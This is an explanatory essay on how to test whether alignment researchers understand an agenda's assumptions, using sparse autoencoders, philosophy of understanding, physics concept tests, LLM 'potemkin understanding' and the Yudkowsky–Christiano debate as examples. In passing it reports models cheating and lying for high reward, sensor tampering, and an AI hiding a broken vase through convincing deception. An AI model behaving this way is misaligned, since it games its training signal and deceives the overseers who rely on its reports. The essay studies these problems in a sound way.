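# Testing whether an alignment researcher understands an agenda's assumptions

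## What an alignment agenda assumes, and why researchers are tested on it

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers and users intend, including in situations that nobody checked during training, and the research field that works on this problem. Developers train modern AI systems by rewarding some outputs over others, rather than writing their behaviour by hand. The resulting system has learned whatever earned the reward, which may differ from what the developers intended. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, says that training produces models that pursue high scores, that the models increasingly cheat and lie to get them, and that penalising the cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. He co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique for training models on people's judgements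 of their answers, and he thinks nobody can yet rely on any of the proposed fixes.

An alignment agenda is a research programme for addressing this. It consists of a problem, a proposed way to solve it, and the assumptions under which the solution would work. There are many agendas, and their proponents (the researchers who work on an agenda and publicly defend it) disagree, sometimes about whether a rival agenda could help at all.

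An agenda's assumptions are claims about the world that could be false, and that have to be true, or nearly true, for its method to bring its goal closer. They are easy to confuse with the agenda's other parts. A goal is an outcome the researchers want, such as catching a model that is deceiving its users, and a method is a procedure they carry out. A slogan, such as "we have to open the black box", expresses an attitude and commits the speaker to very little. One rough way to tell these apart is to consider what it would mean to deny each one. Someone who denies a goal wants something else, and someone who denies a method would do different work. Hardly anyone in the field would bother to deny the slogan. Someone who denies an assumption describes a way the world might really be, and often some competent researcher already believes it.

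Some assumptions also matter more to an agenda than others. An assumption is load-bearing if, were it false, researchers would lose the agenda's reason for expecting the work to help. If another assumption is false, they can usually change the method and continue.

### The sparse autoencoder agenda

Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve another practical goal. These goals include monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous cognition, editing a model's internal mechanisms, and predicting what a model will do in new situations. Interpretability could help with safety because a model's internals might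 reveal that it is cheating even when its output looks fine.

Reading the internals is hard, however. A language model turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers, called activations, with new lists at every layer of the network. Each position in a list corresponds roughly to one neuron. A single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things, so interpreting neurons one at a time mostly fails. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. It spreads each concept over many neurons, and the overlap does little harm as long as only a few concepts are active at a time.

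A sparse autoencoder is a tool for undoing this mixing. It is a small network of two layers that researchers train on the activations of the large one. The first layer, the encoder, turns a list of activations into a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. The second layer, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original activations from the long list. If x stands for the original activations, x̂ for the rebuilt ones and fᵢ for the entries of the long list, a common version of the training minimises

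‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ |fᵢ|, where x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ dᵢ.

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, and the second penalizes using many entries at once. The number λ sets how much accuracy the researchers will give up for a shorter explanation. Researchers call each entry of the long list a latent. Each latent has a direction dᵢ in the space of activations, and b is a fixed offset. For example, 4,000 activations might become 64,000 latents, of which perhaps fifty are above zero on a given word. Researchers then read the passages on which a latent is most active and give it a label, such as "legal contracts" or "flattery", so that, if all goes well, they can read the activations as a short list of named concepts.

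The use of sparse autoencoders to make language models interpretable for safety is an agenda in the sense above. It rests on at least five assumptions:

1. Concepts are directions in the network's activations. (Load-bearing, but only for the concepts that matter to safety.)
2. There are more concepts than neurons, and few concepts are active at once. (Not load-bearing on its own.)
3. The autoencoder recovers the concepts that the model actually uses. (Load-bearing.)
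4. Those concepts do safety work better than simpler tools. (Load-bearing.)
5. This holds for the strongest models. (Load-bearing.)

These markings involve some judgement, and a proponent could dispute them.

Researchers call the first assumption the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that a network combines concepts by adding their directions together, and that a concept's intensity is how far the activations extend along its direction. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish a strong version, in which all concepts work this way, from a weak version, in which some do. They report that the strong version is false for some models and that several lines of work support the weak one. The weak version is enough for the agenda if concepts such as deception are among those that work this way.

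The second assumption explains why researchers adopted this tool. Older techniques for finding structure in activations, such as principal component analysis, cannot find more directions than there are neurons. If networks held fewer concepts than neurons, the older techniques might be enough, and the larger project of reading concepts from activations would still be viable. If many concepts were active at once, the penalty on active latents would push the autoencoder towards wrong answers, which would be a serious problem, but it would be a failure of the third assumption.

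An autoencoder can do well on its training objective without finding the model's own concepts. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a large enough and sparse enough dictionary of latents ends up giving each data point its own latent, which explains less than a smaller dictionary would. They also cite an experiment on OpenAI's language model GPT-4, in which researchers replaced some of the model's activations with reconstructions from an autoencoder with 16 million latents. The model's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power, so the reconstructions had evidently left out something GPT-4 relies on.

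The fourth assumption is easy to overlook because it is a comparison with other methods. The main competitor is the linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on labelled examples to detect one chosen concept in the activations. If a probe caught deception as reliably as the best set of latents while using far fewer resources, the agenda would lose much of its case, even if the latents were real. The 2025 results on sparse autoencoders are mainly evidence about this comparison. Proponents reply that a probe finds only what someone thought to look for. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small network that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face) using Fourier transforms, a strategy that researchers understood only in retrospect. It seems unlikely that anyone would have built a probe for that strategy in advance.

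The fifth matters because much of the worry in alignment concerns the most capable systems, and a tool that worked only on small models would leave most of that worry in place. Scaling up is hard partly because researchers need a separate autoencoder for every layer they want to interpret, and each autoencoder typically has more parameters than the layer itself. In January 2025, Sharkey and colleagues could not say whether the relative compute required rises or falls as models grow.

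### Doing the experiments without the argument

A newcomer to a team working on sparse autoencoders can do skilled work without needing the third or fourth assumption. She might collect activations from a middle layer of an open language model and train a batch of autoencoders on them with different values of λ. She plots reconstruction error against the number of active latents and finds that a change to the encoder lowers error at every level of sparsity. She labels a few hundred latents, checks the labels on fresh text, and writes a clear paper. She needs the first two assumptions, at least as background, because the tool's design makes no sense without them. But she can make every decision she faces using her two measurements, which don't show whether the latents are the model's own concepts or whether a probe would work better for someone with a safety problem.

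The gap would show once her measurements had more than one plausible explanation. Suppose she looks for a latent that tracks the model's refusals of harmful requests and cannot find one. Sharkey and colleagues describe a case like this, in which autoencoders trained on general pretraining text mostly lacked good latents for refusal, while those trained on chat-formatted text had them. A concept may be missing because the model does not use it in the form the researcher expects, because the autoencoder's training text was too narrow, or because the dictionary was too small. A researcher who can state the third assumption sees that these explanations have different consequences for the agenda, while one who cannot may well report that the model has no concept of refusal.

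She would also struggle to answer Nanda's default question for other researchers. He gives it in *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety*, written while he was an interpretability researcher at the AI company Anthropic: "so, why, concretely, does your research direction reduce existential risk from AI?" For sparse autoencoders, any full answer depends on the third, fourth and fifth assumptions. Without them, the newcomer can only repeat the slogan or name respected people who think the work is worthwhile.

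She lacks what people in the field call an inside view, which is a person's own model and argument for a conclusion, held without relying on someone else's authority. (Forecasters also use the phrase to mean a judgement based on the details of a case rather than on base rates.) Nanda applies the idea to particular agendas as well as to whether AI is dangerous, and he treats it as a matter of degree. At first, he thought AI seemed scary because intelligence is important and smart people were worried. His later account included a mechanism, in which training produces a network with an unintended goal that gives it a reason to seek power. Even then, he notes, he was deferring to others on whether human-level AI would arrive and whether it would come from deep learning. The newcomer could likewise have an inside view of superposition while deferring entirely to others on whether any of it helps.

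Deferring is not always a fault. Nanda wrote that he still had big holes in his understanding of how interpretability was supposed to have an impact, but that he did not think this was holding him back much in the short term. Whether good research requires an inside view is a separate, partly empirical question.

### The post on 75 fellows

Some of the concern about newcomers comes from a post on an AI safety forum. Its author had spoken one-to-one with roughly 75 fellows, people on short research placements, at five programmes in AI safety and governance: ERA, IAPS, GovAI, LASR and Pivotal. The author thinks fellows should be able to explain at least one threat model, a step-by-step account of how AI could lead to catastrophe. They should also be able to predict a senior alignment researcher's views on a new question, and to write out their own argument and notice where they are confused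 or deferring to others. The author thinks a large fraction of fellows can do none of these things, and says this is more or less true of the author too.

The post attributes this to four causes. The first is time, since a fellowship lasts 8 to 12 weeks, which is barely enough to get a project going. The second is mentorship. Fellows usually work within a mentor's agenda, and a good mentee is expected to finish a well-defined project, not spend three weeks asking whether the whole approach is right. The third is the job market, where a finished paper counts for a lot and "a more nuanced understanding" is hard for an employer to check. The fourth is social. Fellows in a selective program devoted to existential risk find it awkward to admit that they can't say why the risk exists, so the most confused are the least likely to mention it.

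The author raises a reasonable counterargument. Fellows may gain understanding by doing research, with good mentors and a fair number of dead ends, and those who examined their foundations first might end up with neither the understanding nor the papers. The author partly accepts this and asks for a better balance that keeps the pressure to produce output.

The post reports an impression rather than a measurement. The conversations were career chats, research feedback and casual talk, and the author does not describe a fixed set of questions or count how many people had each ability. The sample leans towards governance fellows, and the author says they are less sure about technical researchers, who are the ones likely to be training autoencoders. The three abilities also concern the case for AI risk in general, so applying the post to a particular agenda's assumptions is an extrapolation.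 If the fourth cause is real, informal conversation would tend to miss confusion, and the true fraction could be higher than the author's impression. It could also be lower, since people who are bad at explaining an argument on the spot can sometimes do it on paper.

The post does give a good reason to want something better than an impression. A chemist can do useful work without a theory of why chemistry matters, because the field is mature and mistakes get corrected through experiments. Alignment researchers get much weaker correction. Nanda suggests asking whether an expert would know if they were wrong, and he contrasts mathematicians, who find out whether their proofs work, with moral philosophers, who mostly don't find out whether their views are right. The newcomer will find out if her autoencoder code is broken, but nothing in her daily work would show her if the fourth assumption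 were false.

### Four checks

Four checks test more directly whether someone understands an agenda's assumptions. In the reconstruction test, a person writes out the agenda's argument, including its assumptions, without sources. A researcher can do this alone, and Nanda recommends a one-hour version for the general argument that AI safety matters. In the ideological Turing test, a person states a view they reject, and judges try to tell the statement from a real proponent's. This suits a critic who wants to show that their criticism addresses the actual agenda. In the third check, a person names falsifiers, which are observations that would count heavily against an assumption, before anyone has made them. A selection panel could ask for these in an interview. In reaction prediction, a person forecasts what an agenda's proponents will say about a new result and why, and a mentor who is a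 proponent can compare the forecast with their own reaction.

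## How understanding differs from fluent imitation, and what a test result can show

Testers need to know what someone who understands an agenda can do that someone who only talks well about it cannot. Some philosophers define understanding roughly as a set of abilities. Alison Hills does so in *Understanding Why* (2015) and in an earlier paper on moral testimony.

Suppose a claim p is true because of q. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* describes Hills's view that a person understands why p is true only if she can follow someone else's explanation of p and explain it in her own words. She must also be able to conclude p from q and, given p, identify q as the reason. If the case changes, she must be able to do the same with a new claim p′ and its reason q′.

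These abilities roughly match the four checks, though the matching is not Hills's own. The example below uses an argument from the sparse autoencoder agenda, where p is the claim that safety teams should train sparse autoencoders as well as probes, and q is the proponents' reason, that a probe finds only what someone thought to look for.

| Ability | What it looks like for this argument | Check that calls on it |
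|---|---|---|
| Follow an explanation | She reads a proponent's case and can say which step supports which | No single check, though all four presuppose it |
| Explain in her own words | She makes the case without the words "latent" or "dictionary" | Reconstruction test, ideological Turing test |
| Go from reason to conclusion | Told only that probes have this limit, she works out why a team might want another tool | Reconstruction test |
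| Go from conclusion to reason | Asked why anyone would pay for autoencoders, she brings up unanticipated concepts | Reconstruction test, ideological Turing test |
| Go from a changed reason to a changed conclusion | Told to suppose that researchers can already list every dangerous concept, she says most of the case for autoencoders over probes is gone | Naming falsifiers, reaction prediction |
| Go from a changed conclusion to a changed reason | Told that a proponent now uses probes for one task and autoencoders for another, she suggests what differs between the tasks | Reaction prediction, ideological Turing test with unprepared questions |

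Answers about the changed cases are the hardest to fake, because an agenda's papers and posts contain no ready answer for a case a tester has just made up.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), Hills points out that someone can accept, on another person's word, that giving to charity is right because we owe help to the very needy, and still have only a dim sense of how the two claims are related. He lacks what Hills calls cognitive control, the ability to work with the relationship and draw further inferences from it. A newcomer to interpretability can be in the same position. She believes her mentor's claim that autoencoders find concepts that probes miss, and it may well be true, but she can't draw further inferences from it.

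Other philosophers dispute that abilities are what sets understanding apart. Emily Sullivan argues that ordinary knowledge takes abilities too, since someone who knows that a traffic light is red would also have got the colour right if it had been green. Kareem Khalifa calls the abilities involved "especially unspecial" and thinks they amount to the ordinary scientific evaluation of explanations. Christoph Kelp imagines an omniscient being who never draws inferences and who, he thinks, would still understand everything. These objections probably matter less to a tester than to a philosopher. A tester needs only the weaker claim that people who understand an argument usually have these abilities and people who don't understand it usually lack them, which neither Sullivan nor Khalifa denies. Hills's own concession is more awkward for testing, because she accepts that the abilities come in degrees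 and is sympathetic to letting the context set the threshold, so any pass mark is partly a choice.

Hills is concerned with why something true is true, whereas an agenda's argument may be wrong. A researcher who is convinced that autoencoders will never beat probes can still understand why others disagree. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Michael Strevens separates the psychological part of grasping something from the part that requires it to be true, so even a conspiracy theorist can grasp how a set of false claims fits together. The four checks measure only the psychological part, so a pass is evidence about the person but not about whether the agenda will work.

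### Stating a concept and using it

The classic description of the failure, at least among alignment researchers, is Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Guessing the Teacher’s Password*. A metal plate stands by a radiator, and a teacher asks the class why the side facing away from the heat is warmer. The teacher has used the phrases "heat convection", "heat conduction" and "radiant heat" during the term, so a student tries one of them, "Eh, maybe because of heat conduction?" Yudkowsky says this isn't even a hypothesis, because it doesn't lead the student to expect anything in particular. If she had used the idea, she would have noticed that conduction gives no reason for the far side to be warmer, and she would have been confused. He contrasts her with a student who has less vocabulary and only pictures something flowing, but who uses that picture to form expectations and holds a match near the cooler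 side to see where the heat goes.

"Superposition" can be a password in the same way. Suppose a newcomer is asked why a neuron responds to several unrelated things, and she says "superposition", which is the accepted answer. If she has no view on whether this should happen less in a network with more neurons than concepts, she has given little more than the password. This is fluent imitation, meaning she can produce an agenda's vocabulary, claims and style but cannot apply its assumptions to a new case.

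Imitation may also be an early stage of learning. A reader who commented on the essay noted that people learn language by copying what others say, and that a teacher who says light is "arglebargle" may not have finished explaining the word. Yudkowsky similarly thinks the phrase "heat conduction" can be a first step if the student goes on to ask what it means and what it leads her to expect. So a newcomer who fails a check in her second week may only be partway through learning, and the result is a poor guide to how well she will eventually understand the agenda.

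Physics teachers have measured a gap much like the one Yudkowsky describes. *Force Concept Inventory* (Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer, 1992) introduced a multiple-choice test of whether students have replaced their commonsense beliefs about motion with Newton's. According to *Evaluating the Force Concept Inventory for different student groups* (2015), the test has 30 questions in six areas, including Newton's three laws and types of force. The wrong options mostly come from years of research into students' misconceptions. In one question, a large truck hits a small car, and the options include the tempting answer that the truck pushes on the car but the car does not push back. By Newton's third law, the two forces are equal. A score of around 60% or more typically counts as a Newtonian understanding. The article *Teaching vs. learning* stresses that the inventory reveals whether students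 "get" such ideas intuitively, not whether they can solve formal, quantitative problems.

Many of them don't get the ideas, even after a course. Hake (1998) collected results from 62 introductory courses with 6,542 students, who took this test or an older one like it before and after the course. He measured each course by its normalised gain, the share of the possible improvement that the class achieved:

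g = (score after − score before) / (100 − score before), with scores in per cent.

The 14 traditional courses had an average gain of 0.23, and the 48 courses that made students discuss and work through ideas in class had an average gain of 0.48. At those rates, a class that starts at 40% would finish at about 54% in a traditional course, which is below the usual threshold, and at about 69% in the other kind. Instructors chose whether to send Hake their results, and those with good results were more likely to, so both averages may be too high.

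The students in the traditional courses had presumably done their problem sets, but Hestenes and colleagues thought such students coped "by rote memorization of isolated fragments". Kim and Pak (2002), in *Students do not overcome conceptual difficulties after solving 1000 traditional problems*, reported that students in Korea still had this problem after a great deal of practice. The newcomer who trains good autoencoders but can't say why anyone needs them is in a similar situation.

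Physicists have argued over what the inventory measures. Heller and Huffman examined it with factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which questions students tend to get right together, and urged caution in interpreting the scores. Halloun and Hestenes gave their own account of its validity in the same journal issue. Alignment agendas also differ greatly from mechanics, because they lack agreed answers and newcomers don't arrive with strong beliefs about them from everyday life. The inventory's design applies to alignment better than its numerical results do. An alignment tester could collect the mistakes that newcomers commonly make about an agenda and offer them as tempting answers.

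### Potemkin understanding

Language models provide a second case. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) begin *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* by arguing that short exams work on people because people misunderstand things in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get the definition and every example wrong in the same way, so one good question can reveal the misunderstanding.

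They put this formally. An interpretation f of a concept labels every relevant piece of text as valid or invalid, f* is the correct interpretation, and F is the set of interpretations that people actually hold. A keystone is a minimal set of questions S such that

if f is in F and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

A person who answers the whole keystone correctly must understand the concept, but this guarantee covers only the interpretations in F. A language model may have a misunderstanding that no person has, in which case it can answer the whole keystone correctly and still be wrong elsewhere. The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages.

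To measure it, they took 32 concepts from literary techniques, game theory and psychological biases, and had seven models define each one. The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. For the concepts a model had defined correctly, the researchers then set it three kinds of task:

- In classification, the model had to say whether an example was a real instance of the concept. The failure rate was 0.55 on a scale where 1 is guessing, which works out at about 28% wrong answers.
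- In generation, it had to produce an instance under given constraints, and it failed 40% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best (23%) and Qwen2-VL worst (62%).
- In editing, it had to change an example so that it did or did not fit the concept, and again it failed 40% of the time.

In one case GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote a verse that did not rhyme, and then recognised the failure. The researchers tested separately for this kind of inconsistency by having models write an example or a non-example and later classify their own work. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is guessing, nine models averaged 0.22, ranging from 0.03 for o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o.

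These rates are weak evidence about current systems, because the models tested date from 2024 and early 2025 and far stronger ones have replaced them. Experts labeled the psychological biases by reading posts in a Reddit forum, and some of the apparent failures there could be reasonable disagreements. The study also had no human comparison group. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that people who understand the concepts would not make such errors, but they support this with examples rather than people's scores.

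The missing comparison matters because the physics results point the other way. The study treats a correct definition as a keystone for people, meaning that anyone who can define a concept can use it. But many physics students can probably recite Newton's third law and still choose the wrong answer about the truck. The researchers partly anticipate this objection, noting that a teacher might not trust a student who can define the quadratic formula until the student has applied it a few times. They therefore simulated longer keystones, which added several correct classifications to the definition, and found that models that passed these were only modestly more reliable on further questions. This addresses the objection for models but does not settle it for people. It is safer to conclude that a correct definition is weak evidence that a person or a model can use the concept, and that how weak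 depends on the kinds of mistakes the respondent could make.

### Four imitators

A tester mostly has to worry about four kinds of imitator, each of whom misunderstands an alignment agenda in a different way. Any of them may be sincere, just as people often believe they understand how pedals drive a bicycle and turn out to be badly wrong.

The memoriser has learned the agenda's argument as a text. She can list the assumptions of the sparse autoencoder agenda in order, with the standard example for each, and will do well on any question with a published answer. She gets stuck when the question changes. For instance, she can't say whether a missing latent for refusal counts against the agenda.

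A researcher who mimics the style of an agenda's proponents may not remember their argument at all. He has picked up their vocabulary, how confident they sound, what they concede and whom they cite. Each of his paragraphs reads well on its own, but his conclusion doesn't depend on his premises, and he could delete an assumption without noticing that anything was missing. Interactional expertise, Harry Collins's term for real mastery of a field's language, requires much more than this.

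The person who predicts people knows the proponents better than she knows their reasons. She has noticed that one researcher always says the dictionary was too small and that another distrusts any result on a toy model, so she can often forecast their reactions to a new paper. Her forecasts would fail if either of them changed their mind for a good reason. A study of physics instructors gives some indirect support for treating this kind of prediction as a separate skill from understanding the subject. Maries and Singh (2020), in *Exploring pedagogical content knowledge of physics instructors using the force concept inventory*, had instructors name the most common wrong answer to each question on the inventory, and compared their choices with the answers of about 900 students. The instructors beat random guessing but missed many common difficulties, and those with more teaching experience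 did no better. They presumably knew the physics, so knowing a subject does not guarantee being able to predict people's answers about it. The study did not look for people like her, who can predict answers without understanding the subject.

The last imitator submits an AI system's answer as his own. Even if the system understood the agenda perfectly, its answer would be no evidence that the applicant did. A harder question may expose potemkin understanding in the system, but a tester shouldn't rely on that, because systems improve.

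### What a pass or a fail is worth

No check sorts these people perfectly from those who understand, so a result can only shift the odds. The likelihood ratio says by how much. For a pass, it is

LR = P(pass | the person understands) / P(pass | the person imitates),

and the ratio for a fail has the two chances of failing in place of the chances of passing. Bayes' rule then says that the odds after the result equal the odds before it multiplied by the ratio. A ratio of 1 means that the result is worthless, however impressive the answer was.

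The numbers in this example are invented. Out of 100 applicants, 40 understand the agenda and 60 are imitators. A panel can use a lenient check, such as a written summary of the agenda, or a strict one, such as live questions about a case that nobody has written about.

| | Lenient check | Strict check |
|---|---|---|
| People who understand and pass | 90% (36 of 40) | 70% (28 of 40) |
| Imitators who pass | 60% (36 of 60) | 10% (6 of 60) |
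| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 1.5 | 7 |
| Chance of understanding after a pass | 50% (36 of 72) | 82% (28 of 34) |
| Likelihood ratio of a fail | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Chance of understanding after a fail | 14% (4 of 28) | 18% (12 of 66) |

Before any check, the chance that a given applicant understands is 40%. Passing the lenient check raises that chance by 10 points, and failing it lowers the chance by 26. With the strict check, a pass raises it by 42 points and a fail lowers it by 22. The lenient check is therefore more informative when someone fails, since applicants who understand rarely fail it, while the strict check is more informative when someone passes, since imitators rarely do.

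A researcher testing herself can learn a lot from an easy check, provided she takes a fail seriously and doesn't read much into a pass. A panel that wants to be confident in the people it selects needs a hard check, and has to accept that it will reject some applicants who understand. In the example, the strict check turns away 12 of the 40 applicants who understand.

The imitators' pass rate also depends on which imitators take the check. If a panel reuses its questions and applicants share them, memorisers start to pass the strict check at about the same rate as people who understand, and the likelihood ratio falls towards 1 even though the questions are the same.

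### When two passes count as one

Suppose the panel adds a second strict check with the same pass rates. It can multiply the two ratios only if, within each group, passing one check makes a person no more likely to pass the other. In that case, passing both gives a ratio of 7 × 7 = 49, which raises the chance that an applicant understands from 40% to 97%.

Imitators are unlikely to behave like that. Suppose the six imitators who passed the first check are all memorisers, and the second check can also be passed from memory, so all six pass again. Of the 28 people who understand and passed the first check, 70% pass the second, which is about 20. About 77% of the 26 applicants with two passes understand, down from 82% after one pass, because the second check removed eight people who understood and no imitators. If the people who understand also repeated their first result exactly, the figure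 would stay at 82% and the second check would add no information.

The general rule is to multiply the first ratio by a ratio for the second check that covers only people who passed the first:

LR(both) = [P(pass A | U) / P(pass A | I)] × [P(pass B | U, passed A) / P(pass B | I, passed A)],

where A and B are the two checks, U stands for understanding and I for imitating. In the case of the six memorisers, the second factor is 0.7 / 1, which is less than 1 and so counts slightly against the applicant.

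A panel therefore does better to choose a second check that would stop the applicants likely to have passed the first without understanding. If they are memorisers, a question about an invented result should stop most of them. If only one of the six gets through, about 95% of the applicants who pass both checks would understand the agenda. An applicant who passed by predicting what proponents would say needs a different follow-up, such as working out what a result implies without mentioning what any proponent would say about it. For an applicant who submits an AI system's answers, the format matters more than the question, because he can pass take-home versions of all four checks in the same way. The panel may learn little more from four such passes than from one.

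## Reconstructing an agenda's argument from a blank page

The reconstruction test doesn't seem to have a standard procedure. In a sensible version, the writer gets the agenda's name and has an hour to set out its argument and assumptions in a blank document, without notes, a search engine or an AI system. A marker then notes which assumption, if any, each line states and whether the argument would still work without it. A researcher testing herself can mark her own text, preferably a day or two later.

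A good reconstruction can mean very different things depending on what the writer had to do to produce it. Take the argument for training autoencoders as well as probes. A probe finds only a concept that someone chose in advance. Some dangerous concepts may be ones nobody has thought of. An autoencoder finds concepts that nobody chose. So a safety team should train autoencoders as well as probes. A writer can handle this argument at four levels:

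- Recall: she writes down those sentences more or less as she read them.
- Paraphrase: she makes the same points in her own words, perhaps comparing a probe to a customs officer who checks only for items on a list.
- Derivation: given the three premises, she works out the conclusion herself, and she also sees that they don't support giving up probes.
- Recovery: someone removes the premise about concepts nobody has thought of and gives her the rest. She notices that the conclusion no longer follows, and supplies what is missing.

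The idea of recovery comes from Yudkowsky's essay *Truly Part of You* (2007), which recommends asking, "Could I regenerate this knowledge if it were somehow deleted from my mind?" A program that stores "seven plus six is thirteen" as a single fact fails this test in his example, because if someone deletes the fact, the program can't get it back until a person types it in again. He also describes a shepherd who drops a pebble into a bucket for each sheep that leaves the fold and takes one out for each that returns. An apprentice who thinks this works by magic won't know what to do if he accidentally drops in an extra pebble.

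Yudkowsky adds that the test gets stricter as more is deleted. He thinks he could prove Pythagoras' theorem again if he lost every proof of it. He is less sure he would notice the theorem if he lost that too, and he leaves open whether he could reinvent the idea of a proof. A tester can likewise remove one premise, or remove the whole argument and leave only the problem.

Some facts can't be rederived, however well someone understands the subject. In *[SEQ RERUN] Truly Part Of You*, a later discussion of the essay, a commenter points out that you could work out that the heavier of two objects moving at the same speed has more kinetic energy, but not the commenter's given name. Alignment arguments contain many facts that can't be deduced, such as how much worse GPT-4 became when researchers replaced some of its activations with an autoencoder's reconstructions. A researcher rebuilding the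 argument could still deduce that it needs evidence about how faithful the reconstructions are. A fair tester therefore asks her what kind of claim is missing and doesn't expect her to deduce the experimental results.

### Yudkowsky's from-scratch criterion

*AGI Ruin* (2022), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains the strictest version of the test. It is a list of 43 points in which MIRI co-founder Yudkowsky explains why he expects artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly any intellectual work people can) to kill everyone.

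In point 39 he says he worked out these difficulties "using the null string as input", meaning nobody prompted him, and that he has little hope of getting real alignment work from people who waited for someone else to persuade them. He doesn't know how to teach the ability. In point 40 he doubts that prize-winning talents from fields with quick feedback would do much better. He thinks they couldn't tell good alignment work from bad, and neither could their funders unless he supervised and evaluated everything. Point 41 gives his criterion for a core alignment researcher, which is "the ability to spontaneously write it from scratch without anybody else prompting you". He says reading the list cannot make anyone such a researcher.

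His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Core alignment research requires noticing new difficulties, and mistakes in the existing analysis, without anyone pointing them out.
2. This is the same ability as being able to write *AGI Ruin* unprompted.
3. Someone with the ability would probably have written something like it.
4. In the years before 2022, nobody except Yudkowsky did.
5. So probably nobody else has the ability.

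The opening premise seems right for at least part of the field. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano agrees that researchers will have to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning for some of the highest-level questions, since companies can build valuable products without solving alignment. But he thinks researchers can also learn a lot from experiments and failures, so plenty of important work may depend less on the ability to reason carefully.

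The claim that the two abilities are the same is much weaker. Most people who understand calculus could not have invented it, and its inventors could not properly justify their use of infinitely small quantities. Yudkowsky equates the abilities because he thinks his list is bound to contain mistakes, and that finding and fixing them takes the same skill as writing it. But a researcher looking for a mistake has the list in front of her, so her task is closer to recovering one premise than to writing the whole list from nothing. By his own account of deletion, that is an easier test. She might understand the argument thoroughly and criticize it well without meeting his criterion. Point 41 is about who can do new basic work, so its standard could be reasonable for that and still be too strict as a test of understanding.

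Silence is also poor evidence of inability. Yudkowsky concedes that some people might have had the knowledge but been unable to write it up comprehensibly, though he isn't hopeful about this. Others might have been busy, or might not have thought the document worth writing. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of people with the ability would write the document and that nobody without it could. Then 70% of those with the ability would stay silent, as would everyone without it, so years of silence would lower a 40% chance that someone has the ability only to 32%.

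If only Yudkowsky can tell good work from bad, nobody else can check whether the people he passes are better researchers than the people he fails. In a discussion of *AGI Ruin*, a commenter quotes the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, who says that anyone writing an overview of AI safety has to make trade-offs based on what they think is most important. So a judge who compares a reconstruction with his own list is partly measuring whether the writer shares his priorities.

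### Christiano's reply and a public trial

Christiano answers point 41 in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He thinks the list is mostly rhetoric or teaching material, which other researchers had no particular reason to prioritise. He says it mainly collects points that people had already made, and that its choice of important ideas reflects Yudkowsky's own interests. He also disputes that nobody else had written anything comparable, citing a report by ARC, the Alignment Research Center, on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows. He says the report describes at least ten difficulties as severe as the twenty or so technical ones in Yudkowsky's list, and that about half of them overlap. One is that an AI that can tamper with its sensors can make things look fine when they aren't. Another is that an AI trained on human judgements will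 also learn the judges' errors.

This is a good counterexample, but Christiano founded ARC, so he is not a neutral judge either. Yudkowsky could also reply that ARC's researchers had been reading him for years and so did not start from nothing. But that objection would rule out nearly everyone in the field, which would make the criterion impossible to test.

Yudkowsky tried a version of the test in public. A highly rated comment on his list claimed that many people could have written it, and readers asked why he had never challenged anyone to. He replied in *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* (2022) that he doesn't really believe in such tests, and that he would fail many that other people built around things they found easy. He still gave readers about a day to write a better list of principles for corrigible AI (AI that lets people correct it or switch it off) than the 2,169-word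 one he was writing that afternoon for a piece of online fiction.

Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, posted 15 principles after about 40 minutes of brainstorming. They included penalising the system for acquiring resources and setting tripwires in its environment. One commenter called it the best list so far. Another objected to his third principle, which was to give the AI the ultimate goal of ceasing to exist. The commenter argued that such a system might destroy the world to make sure nobody rebuilt it. A different entrant spent one to two hours on ideas and up to another hour writing them up, but doubted that Yudkowsky's concept of corrigibility was coherent.

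Christiano declined to write a list because he thought it was the wrong level of abstraction and expected the comparison to come down to taste. He argued instead that corrigibility might be a natural category. Suppose an AI breaks a valuable vase while cleaning your house. If it tells you, you will rate it fairly well. If it makes a feeble attempt to hide the damage, you will catch it and rate it badly. If it buys an identical vase and lies convincingly, you will rate it best. Honesty and convincing deception both get high ratings, while the behaviour between them gets low ones, and he thinks this reflects a real difference between corrigible and incorrigible behaviour.

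The trial had no scoring rules, and entrants could read one another's answers. Yudkowsky chose the topic, so nobody wrote unprompted. Several people produced serious lists within hours of being asked, which counts against the premise that able people would already have written something. Another writer found one of the lists useful enough to spend about three hours expanding it into *Jan Kulveit's Corrigibility Thoughts Distilled*. Christiano's response poses the biggest problem for testers, because under the rules he didn't take part, yet his argument is arguably better evidence of understanding than a list would have been.

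### Using the places where a writer gets stuck

A researcher can get much of the benefit without trying to match anyone, by writing out the argument as far as she can and marking where she gets stuck. The post on 75 fellows recommends this because those places tend to be the assumptions a writer has borrowed from other people.

The researcher may find that she has written "research has shown" where a reason should go, or that she can't replace a technical term with a description of what it does. She can easily check for the second problem by replacing the term with a meaningless code throughout, such as "G1073" for "superposition". If she has explained the idea, a reader should be able to work out roughly what G1073 is. Yudkowsky's *Truly Part of You* cites a similar suggestion Drew McDermott made in 1976, that programmers replace the suggestive English labels in their AI programs with meaningless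 codes and see whether they still admire the result.

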